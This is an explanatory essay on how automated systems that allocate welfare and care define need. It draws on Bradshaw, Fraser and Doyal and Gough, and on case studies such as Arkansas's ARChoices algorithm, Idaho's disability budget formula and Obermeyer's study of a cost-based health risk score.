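# How AI systems should handle disagreement about need when they allocate aid

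## What need means and how aid decisions use it

Governments give out much of their help according to need. Councils let flats to people who need housing, care agencies set weekly hours of home help, and benefit offices decide who needs money and how much. Need here means something a person lacks that gives them a claim to help. Computer systems now make many of these decisions, or prepare them for an official to sign, and every such system contains a definition of who needs help and how much. People disagree about what that definition should be, but the software applies one definition to every applicant, and the officials who use it may never learn that it is disputed.

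Suppose a town's home care service has one free place and two applicants. Ruth is 84 and has advanced Parkinson's disease. She cannot wash or dress alone, and daily visits would keep her clean and safe, though her condition will keep getting worse. Omar is 61 and has had a stroke. He looks after himself slowly and badly, and three months of visits would probably let him live on his own for years. Without them he will probably have to move into a care home. One official would give the place to Ruth because she is worse off, while her colleague would give it to Omar because it will do more for him. They have read the same files and accept the same facts, but they disagree on a value judgment that facts alone cannot settle, and most people would respect the reasons on either side.

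### Four ways of finding need

Much of the vocabulary for such cases comes from Bradshaw's *Taxonomy of social need* (1972), a short chapter for people who ran or studied British social services. Economists had a clear measure of demand, which was whether somebody was ready to pay. Social services seldom charged, so their staff had to identify need some other way, and Bradshaw observed them using four definitions.

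Normative need is the gap between a person's situation and a standard set by experts, such as the British Medical Association's nutritional standard for an adequate diet. Felt need is what people say they want when asked. It is low among people who do not know that a service exists or do not want to admit that they can no longer cope, and officials suspect that it is inflated by people who ask for help without really needing it. Expressed need is felt need turned into action, such as joining a waiting list. HealthKnowledge's *Concepts of Need and Social Justice*, a public health teaching text, gives the example of going to the dentist with toothache. People have comparative need if they share the characteristics of those who receive a service but do not receive it themselves. Some British health authorities used this approach to draw up registers of babies at risk, based on signs such as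 a forceps delivery or an older mother.

Each of Bradshaw's types of need except felt need has an obvious counterpart in software. A questionnaire that awards points applies a normative standard. A queue ordered by application date uses expressed need. A model that learns from past awards who should get the next one uses comparative need. Bradshaw objected that comparative need is judged against the existing level of provision, which may be too low for everybody, and that objection applies to these models too.

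Bradshaw illustrated the four kinds of need with an imaginary housing study. A council wants to know how many of its elderly residents need public housing. The researcher it hires counts them under all four definitions instead of deciding for himself what housing need is. He uses a sample survey to find out who lives in an overcrowded home or one without basic amenities, and who would like to move. The waiting list shows him who has applied, and a comparison with current tenants shows who resembles them. He can then sort people by which definitions they meet, and the council can choose which combinations to treat as real need.

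Two of those groups have competing claims. One is people in bad housing who want to move but have never applied. The other is people who have applied and who resemble the current tenants, but whose present homes meet the council's standard. Bradshaw's council might decide to put the non-applicants first. A council that simply works down its waiting list puts the applicants first without anyone deciding to, because the non-applicants are not on the list.

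Bradshaw's taxonomy sorts claims of need without ranking them, and he acknowledged that the policymaker still has to choose. *Social Need Revisited*, a later article, applied the taxonomy to a district housing authority's assessment of who needs sheltered housing. It reported fundamental problems both with the approach and with using a word like "need" to make policy at all. Those problems are a reason not to expect the four kinds of need to provide a ready-made scoring rule, but the taxonomy can still show which kind an office has been counting.

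### Harm and benefit

Bradshaw's kinds of need differ in who identifies the need and from what evidence, but philosophers still disagree, after decades of argument, about what need is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* starts from a challenge by Brian Barry. He held that saying someone needs a thing always means they need it for some purpose, so the moral importance of the need comes entirely from that purpose. An arsonist needs a match, but nobody has a reason to give him one. David Wiggins replied that some needs already include their purpose, because they are for things a human being must have to avoid harm. A baby's need for a clean nappy requires no further explanation. Wiggins calls a need vital when going without would be bad, the need is inflexible, and hardly anything else would do instead.

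Len Doyal and Ian Gough made need something officials could measure. They define serious harm as losing the ability to take part in one's form of life, whatever it is. Physical health and autonomy, meaning the mental ability to weigh options and decide between them, protect against this harm everywhere. They place intermediate needs below these two, including clean water, protective housing, economic security and security in childhood, and below those, indicators that statisticians can collect. David Miller ties harm more closely to place. He holds that a person is harmed when she cannot live a minimally decent life in her own society, so literacy is a need in a technologically advanced country and may not be one elsewhere. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, finds Wiggins's account inadequate and proposes that a person needs something when the expected quality of her life depends on getting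 it.

Health economists mostly define need instead as capacity to benefit. A person needs a service to the extent that it would help them, so someone whose condition has no effective treatment may suffer but does not need treatment. According to HealthKnowledge, Britain's National Health Service often uses this definition. HealthKnowledge also separates the need for health, which includes conditions nobody can treat, from the need for health care. The definition appeals to anyone with a fixed budget because it directs money to where it does some good. But it also implies that if home visits could do nothing for Ruth, she would not need them, however bad her state, and many people find this hard to accept. Defenders of the definition can answer that she needs something else and that giving her home visits would waste a place, which is a fair answer when something else is available.

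The harm accounts have the opposite problem. If the worst off always come first, a few people whom help can barely improve may use up all the aid, while others who could have recovered do not. Culyer and Wagstaff (1992), in *Need, equity and equality in health and health care*, compared four rules for sharing out health care: equal spending per head, and spending in proportion to need, to a person's starting health, or to capacity to benefit. All four produced anomalies and inequity, and so did equal access. Only equality of health itself avoided these problems, but it is a goal and gives an office little guidance on the next case. *Competing principles for allocating health care resources* later set out eight principles of justice and quantified them, and the resulting allocations diverged. Culyer, in *Equity*, called the language of need common but ill-defined.

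### Who interprets needs

The philosopher Nancy Fraser argues in *Women, Welfare and the Politics of Need Interpretation* (1987) that people also fight over how needs are defined, and that this is sometimes the main dispute. In her account, people debating welfare usually treat the definition of a group's needs as self-evident and argue about whether the state should meet those needs and to what degree.

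Fraser's evidence was the American welfare system of the time. Programmes tied to paid work, such as unemployment insurance, treated recipients as holders of rights and supervised them lightly. Programmes for poor households made up for what officials regarded as family failure, usually the lack of a male breadwinner, and had more intrusive controls. Both sets of programmes assumed a family with an earning husband and a wife at home, which by her count still described fewer than 15 per cent of American families. Nearly all the rules were officially neutral between men and women, but they still contained an interpretation of what women need.

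Fraser's clearest example of how agreement about need gives way is homelessness. In her essay "Struggle over Needs", in *Fortunes of Feminism*, she grants that homeless people need shelter to live, which hardly anyone disputes. She calls this a thin need. She then asks whether, more specifically, they need to sleep undisturbed beside a hot air vent, a bed in a temporary shelter, or a permanent home. If they need a permanent home, do they also need rent subsidies, a job, or day care for their children? Each answer depends on a chain of further purposes, and people tend to disagree more when they spell the chain out, so it matters who does this. In a later interview with the magazine Eurozine, *Emancipation is not an all or nothing affair*, Fraser said people have a right to take part in defining their own needs.

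*On Nancy Fraser's "Women, Welfare and the Politics of Need Interpretation"* objects that this leaves needs without a foundation, because if every account of need is somebody's interpretation, it is unclear why we should prefer one to another. In *The Struggle over Needs*, Fraser (1989) denies that all interpretations are equally good. She would judge them by how people arrived at them, preferring processes that are democratic, equal and fair, and by their results, preferring interpretations that do not put some groups at a disadvantage to others. The two tests can conflict, since a fair vote may pick a definition that disadvantages a minority, and Fraser says only that one must balance them. An outsider can still apply both tests to a welfare office by asking whether anyone like Ruth or Omar helped make the rule that ranks them, and whom the rule leaves worse off.

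### What full information leaves open

Real officials often disagree because they know too little, though that may not be why these two disagree. If a specialist told them that Omar had almost no chance of recovery, the colleague who chose him would probably change her mind. Many disagreements in welfare offices must be like this, and better records and forecasts would reduce them.

Even if the officials knew exactly how Ruth and Omar would each live, year by year, with and without the visits, they would disagree as much as before. They would be certain that Ruth is worse off and that Omar would gain more, so each official would find her own reason confirmed. Bradshaw took the explanation from an earlier writer, Ronald Walton. "X is in need" looks like a plain fact but contains more than one claim: X is in a certain state, that state is incompatible with the society's values, and so it ought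 to change. Evidence can establish what state X is in, but it can't supply the values used to judge that state.

Barry's argument is useful even to those who side with Wiggins. Once an office fixes the purpose of its aid, many questions about need become factual. If home care exists to keep people out of institutions, Omar needs the place more, and a good enough forecast will show it. If it exists to relieve the worst daily hardship, Ruth needs it more. More data sharpens the answer under each purpose but doesn't settle which purpose to choose, and neither does a tighter definition of need. Davies, in *Medical need and health need*, concludes that definitions cannot resolve the political question of whether public health care should cover needs that relate to a person's health, needs that relate to medical institutions, or only those that are both.

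### Needs beyond dispute

A good objection to all this is that some needs are not in dispute. A person without food or water will die, and dismissing that fact is not a rival interpretation of need. In *Thinking about Human Need*, Doyal defends objective and universal needs partly on the political ground that relativists cannot account for the serious harm that cultures do to their own vulnerable members in the name of cultural purity. Fraser concedes part of the point by recognizing thin needs. Bradshaw does too, since people who count as needy under all four of his definitions are the least controversial cases of need.

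Agreement among the rival definitions of need is very useful to an aid system. A programme that turns away a starving family has failed by every standard that anyone defends, and its designers cannot excuse the failure by saying that need is contested. The definitions also agree on many comparisons between applicants. If one applicant is worse off than another, would gain more from aid, and has asked for help, that applicant comes first under all of them.

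The philosopher Kate Soper, in *A Theory of Human Need*, an essay on Doyal and Gough's book of the same name, argues that the more a theory of universal needs keeps to basic goals, the less it offends relativists and the less it helps anyone make policy. A council can know that everybody needs protective housing and still not know whether a damp flat with a working heater counts. Roger Crisp, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, would set a threshold that excludes trivial needs, so that no number of minor headaches could outweigh one kidney transplant. He admits that the key question for his view is where the threshold falls.

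Scarcity is an even bigger problem. Ruth's need for help with washing is as undisputed as any need in a rich country, and few would deny that Omar needs help to keep living at home, but the town has only one place. Agreeing that both claims are genuine doesn't help an aid office choose between them, and aid offices spend much of their time on claims like these.

### Eligibility, quantity and priority

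Officials use need differently in three kinds of allocation decision: eligibility (whether a person gets aid), quantity (how much they get) and priority (the order in which people receive it). Bradshaw's council faced decisions about eligibility and priority. It could declare certain groups to be in real need and build enough homes for all of them or, if it had too few homes, decide which groups came first.

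Eligibility usually depends on a cut-off, the score at which a person starts to qualify. Because need varies gradually, two people with almost the same difficulties can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, and one may get full aid and the other none. A priority list can also contain a less visible cut-off in its rules for joining. The housing waiting lists that Bradshaw described ranked applicants, but the rules for joining might already have excluded owner-occupiers, newcomers to the district and people who had refused a first offer.

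The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a food example to show how need can determine the amount each person gets. One person is 1,000 kilocalories a day short of a healthy diet, another is 500 short, and there are 600 to share. Giving in proportion to need means 400 for the first person and 200 for the second, which leaves them 600 and 300 short. Leaving them equally short means giving 550 and 50, so that each lacks 450. A third rule counts gains for the needier person double, because she started with twice the shortfall. Under that rule she gets all 600, unless the weights are recalculated along the way, and ends up 400 short while the other person is still 500 short. All three rules distribute according to need, and they give different answers even though everyone in the example has full information. The encyclopedia concludes that under scarcity none of them is uniquely defensible.

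Priority matters most when a good can't be divided, such as a kidney or the last place in a home care service. In *Local Justice*, the political theorist Jon Elster studied how institutions make such choices, including which patients receive organ transplants, which students a college admits, and which workers a firm lays off. He calls the principles and procedures they use "local justice". The economist Alvin Roth (1993), in a review also called *Local Justice*, gives other examples from the book, such as who should leave the army first when a war ends and which children get into a particular kindergarten. Market prices don't settle these choices, and procedures vary widely between institutions. A programmer looking for the accepted way to rank people by need will therefore find many, each used by a particular institution.

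### Three types of system

The software falls into three broad types. A rule-based system applies written rules or adds up points for answers, so its definition of need is in the rules, where a patient reader can find it. A predictive model uses patterns in past records to estimate an outcome for a person, such as a fall or a hospital stay. Its definition of need is largely the choice of outcome, which few people outside the project examine. A language model is AI that is trained on large amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary language. It can rank Ruth and Omar without anyone having written down a definition of need. The newer types are not the only ones to worry about, because the best-known welfare failures involved simple rules as well as learned models. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts against benefit recipients by averaging their income, while the Dutch childcare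 benefits scandal involved a learned model that picked out claims for checking.

Designers who accept that officials and citizens will go on disagreeing about need have three options. The system can represent the disagreement by calculating the result under several definitions of need and showing where the results differ. It can defer by passing the case to a person to decide. Or it can decide and flag the judgment, stating that Omar came first because the programme ranks people by what they stand to gain, and that a programme that put the worst off first would have chosen Ruth.

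## Listing the value judgments and who may settle them

Somebody has to notice a value judgment before designers can flag it, pass the case to a person, or calculate results under several definitions of need. The designers' first task is therefore to go through the planned system, from the assessor's first question to the final number, and list every point where a different, defensible choice would change some people's results.

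For home care, the list has at least seven value judgments. Does the system assess the person alone, or a household whose members could help? Over what period does it measure difficulty? Which outcome does it measure? How much weight does each answer get, and what score qualifies someone for help? How does the system treat a blank answer? Is it worse to turn away somebody who needs help or to help somebody who could manage without it?

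### One person, five scoring rules

American home care shows how much these choices matter, because several states apply different scoring rules to the same questionnaire. Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, generally pays for extended care at home only if a person needs the level of care that an institution such as a nursing home gives. Federal law requires this test but lets each state define it. For *Calculated Need*, a report for the advocacy group Upturn, Osman, Paul and Weil obtained the rules of four states and Washington, DC. All five use a home care assessment of more than 250 questions from interRAI, a non-profit research group. They ran one real person's answers through all five sets of rules.

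The person came from Missouri and had had a stroke. They also had heart failure, diabetes and lung disease, were incontinent, had constant trouble with balance, and needed some help with dressing and a lot with housework and shopping. Nebraska and Mississippi would have accepted them, but Missouri, New Jersey and DC would not. Mississippi's rules gave them 87.5 points, with 50 needed to qualify, and DC's gave them 7, with 9 needed. One case cannot show how often the five systems disagree, but anyone who has the rules can repeat the arithmetic. Upturn opposes such scoring altogether.

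Much of the gap comes from choices that look technical. For most daily activities, interRAI asks what help a person needed in the past three days, so someone whose pain comes and goes may appear to need none. DC used to look back seven days. When legal advocates objected to the shorter period, the city's Medicaid agency replied that people remember three days more accurately and could ask for another appointment if those days were unusual. The weights also differ. In New Jersey, anyone who needs limited help with three basic activities, such as bathing and eating, qualifies. In DC, the same person gets one point for each activity and falls six points short of qualifying. Of the five, only Nebraska counts how far a person relies on unpaid help from family and friends.

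Nebraska's records also contain an explicit decision about which mistake is worse. The state's consultants noted that its new rules accepted a larger share of people than the rules of five other states, and asked whether officials wanted to tighten them. According to the minutes, one official replied that wrongly refusing people was a greater worry than wrongly accepting them, and that a high acceptance rate matched the state's values. Many people would agree, but the official said this in a private meeting, and outsiders know about it only because Upturn requested the minutes.

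### A filled-in list

Each entry also needs to state whether the law already settles the choice, who has authority to settle it if not, and where the public can read the result. A list for the town that has to choose between Ruth and Omar might look like this.

| Where a judgment enters | Choice in the draft system | Does the law settle it? | Who has authority | Where the public can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
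| Person or household | Takes off hours that a partner could cover | No | The elected council | Nowhere yet |
| Period | Help needed over the past seven days | No | The head of social care | Assessors' manual, online |
| Outcome | Hours of help with washing, dressing and eating | Partly: the law names the tasks but not the hours | The elected council | Scheme rules |
| Weights | Washing counts double | No | The elected council, but the software supplier chose it | Nowhere yet |
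| Cut-off | 20 points out of 60 | Yes | Nobody locally | The regulation |
| Missing answers | A blank means "no help needed" | No | The head of social care, but a programmer chose it | Nowhere yet |
| Cost of each error | A wrong refusal is twice as bad as a wrong award | No | The elected council | Council minutes |

Three entries have no public record, and in two of them the person who made the choice had no authority to make it. The town may still keep both defaults. Washing may deserve double weight, because somebody who cannot wash alone needs a visit most days, but the council should know that this favours Ruth, who cannot, over Omar, who manages slowly. The rule about blanks would hurt Omar if his stroke made forms difficult for him.

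The column about the law is the easiest to get wrong, because software that carries out a regulation can also change it. Nebraska's regulations cover bathing each part of the body. The interRAI question that feeds the state's algorithm leaves out the hair and back, so a person who cannot wash their back counts as needing no help with bathing. Missouri's regulations count help with stairs towards a person's mobility score, but the interRAI question excludes stairs. Osman and colleagues note that a state must give public notice and invite comments when it amends a regulation, but not when it turns the regulation into an algorithm.

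### Arkansas: an unannounced change of method

For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care each disabled Medicaid recipient should get, according to a case digest on the legal research site Midpage. They used an electronic assessment but could depart from it. A programme for older people allowed up to 48 hours a week, and one for younger adults allowed up to 56.

On 1 January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services merged the two programmes into ARChoices and took the decision away from the nurses. An interRAI algorithm sorted people into groups by their diagnoses and answers, and each group had a set number of hours. Most people were limited to fewer than 40 hours a week, though those who, for example, breathed with the help of a machine could get more, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula* (2018). Only about 60 of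 the assessment's items affected the result, and on some, a score of three instead of four could reduce a person's care by dozens of hours a month. The algorithm fixed how much care one group should get relative to another, and the state chose the actual hours.

Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32 although her condition had not improved. Recipients who sued put their average loss at 43 per cent, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The plaintiffs in a later case, *Elder v. Putnam* (2021), said that about half the people on the programme had lost services. Officials answered that many people had gained hours and that the nurses' decisions had been open to favouritism. Recipients replied that the state had produced no data on gains or losses and no evidence of favouritism.

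The errors came out in federal court after Ethel Jacobs, an elderly recipient, sued. At the trial in October 2016, her lawyer, Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas, asked the algorithm's developer, Brant Fries, to work out her group by hand. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. The company that installed it had picked a version that left out diabetes problems, and Fries later estimated that this had hurt about 19 per cent of recipients. Officials also learned of a separate coding mistake about cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, usually too few.

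The cerebral palsy mistake was clearly a bug, but Fries refused to call the diabetes omission an error. He described it as a very marginal call, and New York used the same version. If he is right, Arkansas had two defensible versions of its formula, and a software company chose between them without the department noticing.

In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas found for Jacobs on her claim about inadequate notice but for the state on her claim that the system lacked ascertainable standards. De Liban then sued in state court for seven recipients, challenging the way the department had adopted the algorithm. Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily stopped the department from cutting their hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court unanimously upheld his order in November 2017.

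In his main ruling, on 14 May 2018, Griffen barred the algorithm until the department adopted it properly. State law required at least 30 days' public notice of a new rule and a chance to comment. Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes* that the department's notice about ARChoices had not mentioned the new way of setting hours, and that its letter to recipients had promised "the same services". Within days of the ruling, the department got legislators to approve an emergency rule, and Griffen held it in contempt for what he called "a manufactured emergency". The state Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding in April 2019, by five votes to two.

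None of these courts decided how many hours of care a person with cerebral palsy should get. By October 2018 the department had held five public hearings and adopted a permanent rule, and Griffen let the same algorithm return. The hearings still had an effect. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that Kim Hammer, who chaired the legislative panel that approved the rule, told disabled people who had testified that it was not the system legislators wanted for them. The department switched to another method in January 2019, but *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, by the plaintiffs' lawyers, reports that the replacement found 30 per cent of the people on the programme ineligible for any care. The department now announces its changes, and a *Notice of Rule Making* from the Arkansas Department of Human Services invited 30 days of comments on revisions to the new tool's manual, proposed to take effect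 on 1 September 2026.

### Idaho: a budget formula built on bad records

Unlike Arkansas, which bought its formula, Idaho built its own. Idaho's Medicaid programme for adults with developmental disabilities had about 3,600 participants, each with an annual budget that the cost of their care could not exceed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) in K.W. v. Armstrong describes how the state calculated the budgets. An assessor visited, ticked boxes on a six-page form and typed the results into a computer. The software started from a fixed sum, called the constant, and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. For one woman, K.C., the constant was $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation.

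In July 2011 the department changed the constant, the weights and the list of factors, and many budgets fell. Courthouse News reported that the starting figure had dropped from $54,965 to $24,476. A lower constant does not necessarily mean an equal cut, since the other factors can add money back, but participants had no way to check. Their notices gave the new amount without a reason. The department called its formula a trade secret, according to the page on *K.W. v. Armstrong* from the ACLU of Idaho, which was on the plaintiffs' side.

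The lawsuit revealed the formula and the data behind it. The department had started with 3,512 participant records from 2009 and 2010. It threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Hundreds more had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in its systems, and others were incomplete or unbelievable, including one with a budget of $24 million. Staff loaded 998 records into their statistical software, but it could use only 733, about a fifth of the original number. One region had far too few records for its size. The department argued that 733 was still a statistically significant sample. Judge Lynn Winmill replied that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones and a lack of quality control.

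The department's staff estimated that the tool gave between 10 and 15 per cent of participants too little, which would be several hundred people. The department argued that the average participant spent less than their budget, but Winmill answered that "averages do not negate specifics". The department knew it had to recalibrate the tool every year but had not done so, and it had never counted how many budgets were too low. Before it abolished human reconsideration, reviewers had raised 62 per cent of the budgets they looked at. People who ask for a review are more likely to have a bad budget, so that figure overstates the tool's general error rate, but it also shows how much the department lost by dropping the reviews. An entry for the consequences of each kind of error would have forced someone to say how many inadequate budgets the state would accept.

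Winmill ordered the department to add substantial safeguards because its system "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", according to the ACLU's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare* (2016). In its *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (June 2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho confirmed a right to inspect and copy budget information without redactions. A settlement that year required a new system built with participants' input. It also required a written standard for granting a higher budget on grounds of health and safety, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. The department missed its three-year deadline to fix the budget system. The court set a final deadline of June 2022, and in 2024 it appointed a special master to speed up the work. The ACLU of Idaho's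 page, last updated in November 2025, still lists no replacement in use.

### Need, duty and cost

Idaho's software converted ticked boxes directly into a sum of money, so a participant whose budget fell could not tell whether the state thought he needed less, had decided to meet fewer of his needs, or had cut what it would pay for them. English law treats these as separate questions. In R (KM) v Cambridgeshire County Council (2012), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a man in his twenties who was born blind and had serious physical and learning disabilities. His council had offered him £84,678 a year to buy his own care. His side argued that this was far too little and that the council had not explained the figure.

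Lord Wilson, who gave the leading judgment, said a council must ask what the person needs, which of those needs it must arrange services to meet, what those services are, and what they reasonably cost. Money can affect which needs the council must meet. Government guidance at the time sorted needs into four bands, from low to critical, and a council short of funds could decide to pay only for the higher bands. But once a need fell within the bands it had chosen, the council had to meet it even if its budget was tight.

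Cambridgeshire used a points system to turn the man's assessed needs into an indicative sum. The court accepted this as a starting point, as long as the council then costed the services he required in reasonable detail and checked the sum against them. The council's first explanation had been inadequate, but the court thought its later ones were good enough, and he lost his appeal. Parliament has since replaced the law for adults in England with the Care Act 2014, under which a national threshold applies.

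A designer anywhere can use Lord Wilson's questions to sort the list. The period and the treatment of blank answers help to establish what a person needs, so nobody should adjust them to save money. The cut-off determines which needs the agency will meet, and the agency may legitimately base it on a limited budget if it says so openly. Hourly rates belong under cost and are mostly a matter of fact. Idaho's constant mixes all three questions, and an agency that finds such a number on its list should split it up.

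### The Allegheny audit

An early list of this kind came from outside government and concerned child protection rather than aid. *The Devil is in the Details* (Gerchick, Jegede, Shah and colleagues, 2023) audited the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county around Pittsburgh introduced in 2016 to help staff respond to reports that a child might be suffering abuse or neglect. The tool estimates the chance that a child will enter foster care within two years, and workers use the score to help decide how much attention to give the case (*AI Mismatches*, 2025). Several entries from the home care list reappear here: the period (two years), the outcome (foster care) and the scoring rule, which gave each household the highest score of any child in it.

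The audit also listed the choice of which records the model may use, which the home care list lacks. The county could draw on records of families' use of public programmes. Critics said that such records mostly identify poor families, who then face more scrutiny. The tool's creators defended using the data because it made predictions more accurate. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that Gerchick and colleagues argued that this defence rests on a value that others may contest. They treated the developers' design decisions as policy choices made without democratic oversight. The staff who used the scores could not provide that oversight. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes research in which call screeners had so little information about the tool that they made a game of figuring out how it worked.

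The same county's housing tool contains a value judgment in the way it adds risk scores. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) explains that three models predict whether a person will, in the next 12 months, go to jail, enter hospital for a mental health or similar crisis, or visit an emergency room at least four times. The software groups the three scores, adds them and converts the total to a number from 1 to 10. Unless the groupings differ, this gives a likely jail stay the same weight as a likely hospital stay. Equal weights may be right, but they need to be justified, just as unequal weights would.

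### Which choices need consultation

Officials can fairly object that no agency could consult the public on all of this. Each of interRAI's 250 questions has a scale, a period and a wording that someone might dispute. Delay also harms people. While Griffen's order barred the Arkansas algorithm, the department said it had no approved way to assess anyone. By the end of August 2018, 1,869 new enrollees were waiting for their first hours of care and 2,411 existing recipients were overdue for reassessment. Luke Mattingly, who ran an agency for older people in the state, told legislators that 30 hours goes a long way for someone who has none, though he agreed that the cuts had been wrong.

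Arkansas could have avoided much of that delay by mentioning the new method in the notice it had to publish anyway. It could also have asked earlier who had authority over the method. Legal Aid argued that nurses could go back to deciding hours. People were already going without care in June 2018, when a federal Medicaid official wrote that his agency would not approve professional discretion. De Liban replied that the state had sent the official a short and slanted letter, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's report on the exchange.

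The complaint is a good reason not to consult on everything, but an agency should still list every value judgment. It can decide which entries need consultation by changing each one, rerunning past cases and seeing whose results change. Missouri's experience suggests this works. The state published a draft of its algorithm in December 2018, and advocates struggled to judge it from the rules alone. Upturn and a local legal aid group then ran a sample of real assessments through it and found that as many as 66 per cent of current recipients would lose eligibility, which the state had not intended. A consultant's check of a revised version put the loss at 19 per cent. For the version fully introduced in October 2024, the state estimated 8 to 9 per cent. Accepting a loss of that size is still a political choice, but by then officials knew roughly how many recipients would lose eligibility.

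Some entries need consultation even if they change nobody's result today, because they decide who loses when the budget shrinks. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares serving people strictly by rank with giving each group a fixed share. Suppose 60 people have severe needs, 80 moderate and 60 mild, and there are 100 places. Ranking serves all 60 severe cases, 40 moderate ones and no mild ones. Fixed shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent serve 50, 30 and 20 people. If the budget halves, fixed shares halve everybody's chances, while ranking still serves 50 severe cases but no moderate ones. Either rule is defensible, and people in the moderate group have an obvious interest in hearing about the choice before the cut.

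Consultation may also change nothing. In DC, the Medicaid agency turned down every objection that Osman and colleagues describe. It refused to put the assessment online, citing interRAI's copyright, although interRAI sells the form and manual for $71.95. It began using the new process in July 2018, several months before it opened the rule on the assessment for comment. By April 2019 it had reassessed 1,591 people, and 14 per cent of them had lost their home care. Still, the agency had to answer objections in writing. When advocates complained that the scoring ignored dementia, it replied that it scored behaviours and abilities instead of the diagnosis. Anyone can compare that reply with the algorithm, which uses none of the questions in interRAI's section on cognition.

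## Choosing the measure of need

The outcome usually changes more results than any other entry on a list like the town's. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues call the choice of what to predict perhaps the most important decision in building a predictive model.

The town council wants its draft system to help people who have trouble living at home. Its staff measure that trouble as hours of help with washing, dressing and eating, because an assessor can ask about those, and the software adds up the answers for the past seven days. This leaves out loneliness, because the staff chose only those three tasks, and a bad spell two weeks ago, because they chose a seven-day period. It also leaves out Omar's chance of recovery, because the hours of help he needs today carry no information about next year. These choices settle the argument between the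 two officials in Ruth's favour before the council sees the totals.

### Four candidate measures

Most systems use one of four measures of need, or a mixture of them.

| Measure | What the office counts | Who would get the place | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present severity | Help the person needs now | Ruth | It sends aid to the worst hardship, and an assessor can observe it |
| Risk of future harm | Chance of a bad event within some period | Probably Ruth if the event is a fall, perhaps Omar if it is a move into a care home | Help can arrive before the harm does |
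| Expected gain | Difference the help would make | Omar | A limited budget does the most good |
| Past use of services | Earlier spending, visits or stays | Whoever has had more care | The records already exist and cost little to use |

Severity favours people with lasting conditions such as Ruth's. Past use of services favours people who have already reached them, and works against anyone who stayed away because of distance, cost or distrust. Omar's hospital stay after his stroke might put him ahead of Ruth on this measure, for a reason neither official gave.

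A person's risk is easy to confuse with how much they would gain from help. Suppose visits would cut one applicant's chance of entering a care home from 80 to 75 per cent, and another's from 50 to 10 per cent. The first applicant is at greater risk, but the second would gain more. Designers still tend to predict risk because gain is harder to estimate. An ordinary record shows what happened to a person either with help or without it, so estimating gain requires a comparison between similar people, ideally from a randomised trial.

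Many programmes assume that the people in greatest need will benefit most from help. The hospitals that Obermeyer and colleagues studied made this assumption about extra care for patients. It may hold for some kinds of help, but *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites Haushofer and colleagues' evaluation of a Kenyan cash transfer, in which the people who gained most were not always the poorest.

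### Health spending as a measure of illness

The best-known case of a flawed measure of need comes from American hospitals in the 2010s. Many ran programmes that gave patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places were expensive, so hospitals used commercial software to find candidates. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year.

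Obermeyer and colleagues obtained one large hospital's scores for 2013 to 2015, the data used to calculate them, and the patients' health records, a combination that outsiders seldom see. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as white. The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrollment, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

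The score predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for white patients, and their blood pressure and blood sugar were worse too. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate forecast of cost made them look healthier than they were. Everyone in the study had insurance, and the researchers point to other barriers to care, such as transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and discrimination.

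They then trained three new models on the same patients, with the same inputs and method, and changed only the outcome each one predicted. They looked at the patients each model ranked in the top 3 per cent.

| Outcome the model predicted | Black patients' share of the top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
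| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each model was best at predicting the outcome it was trained on and did acceptably on the others. The choice of outcome nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, but a buyer who compared the models only on accuracy might have thought it unimportant.

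People often quote a bigger change from the same study, from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. That figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers kept the original scores but swapped healthier white patients above the 97th percentile for sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally sick at that cutoff. It measures how far the original ranking was from treating equally sick patients equally. The rise from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent is the better guide to what a hospital could expect from changing only the outcome that the algorithm predicts.

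Doctors' decisions made little difference to the share of Black patients enrolled. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2 per cent.

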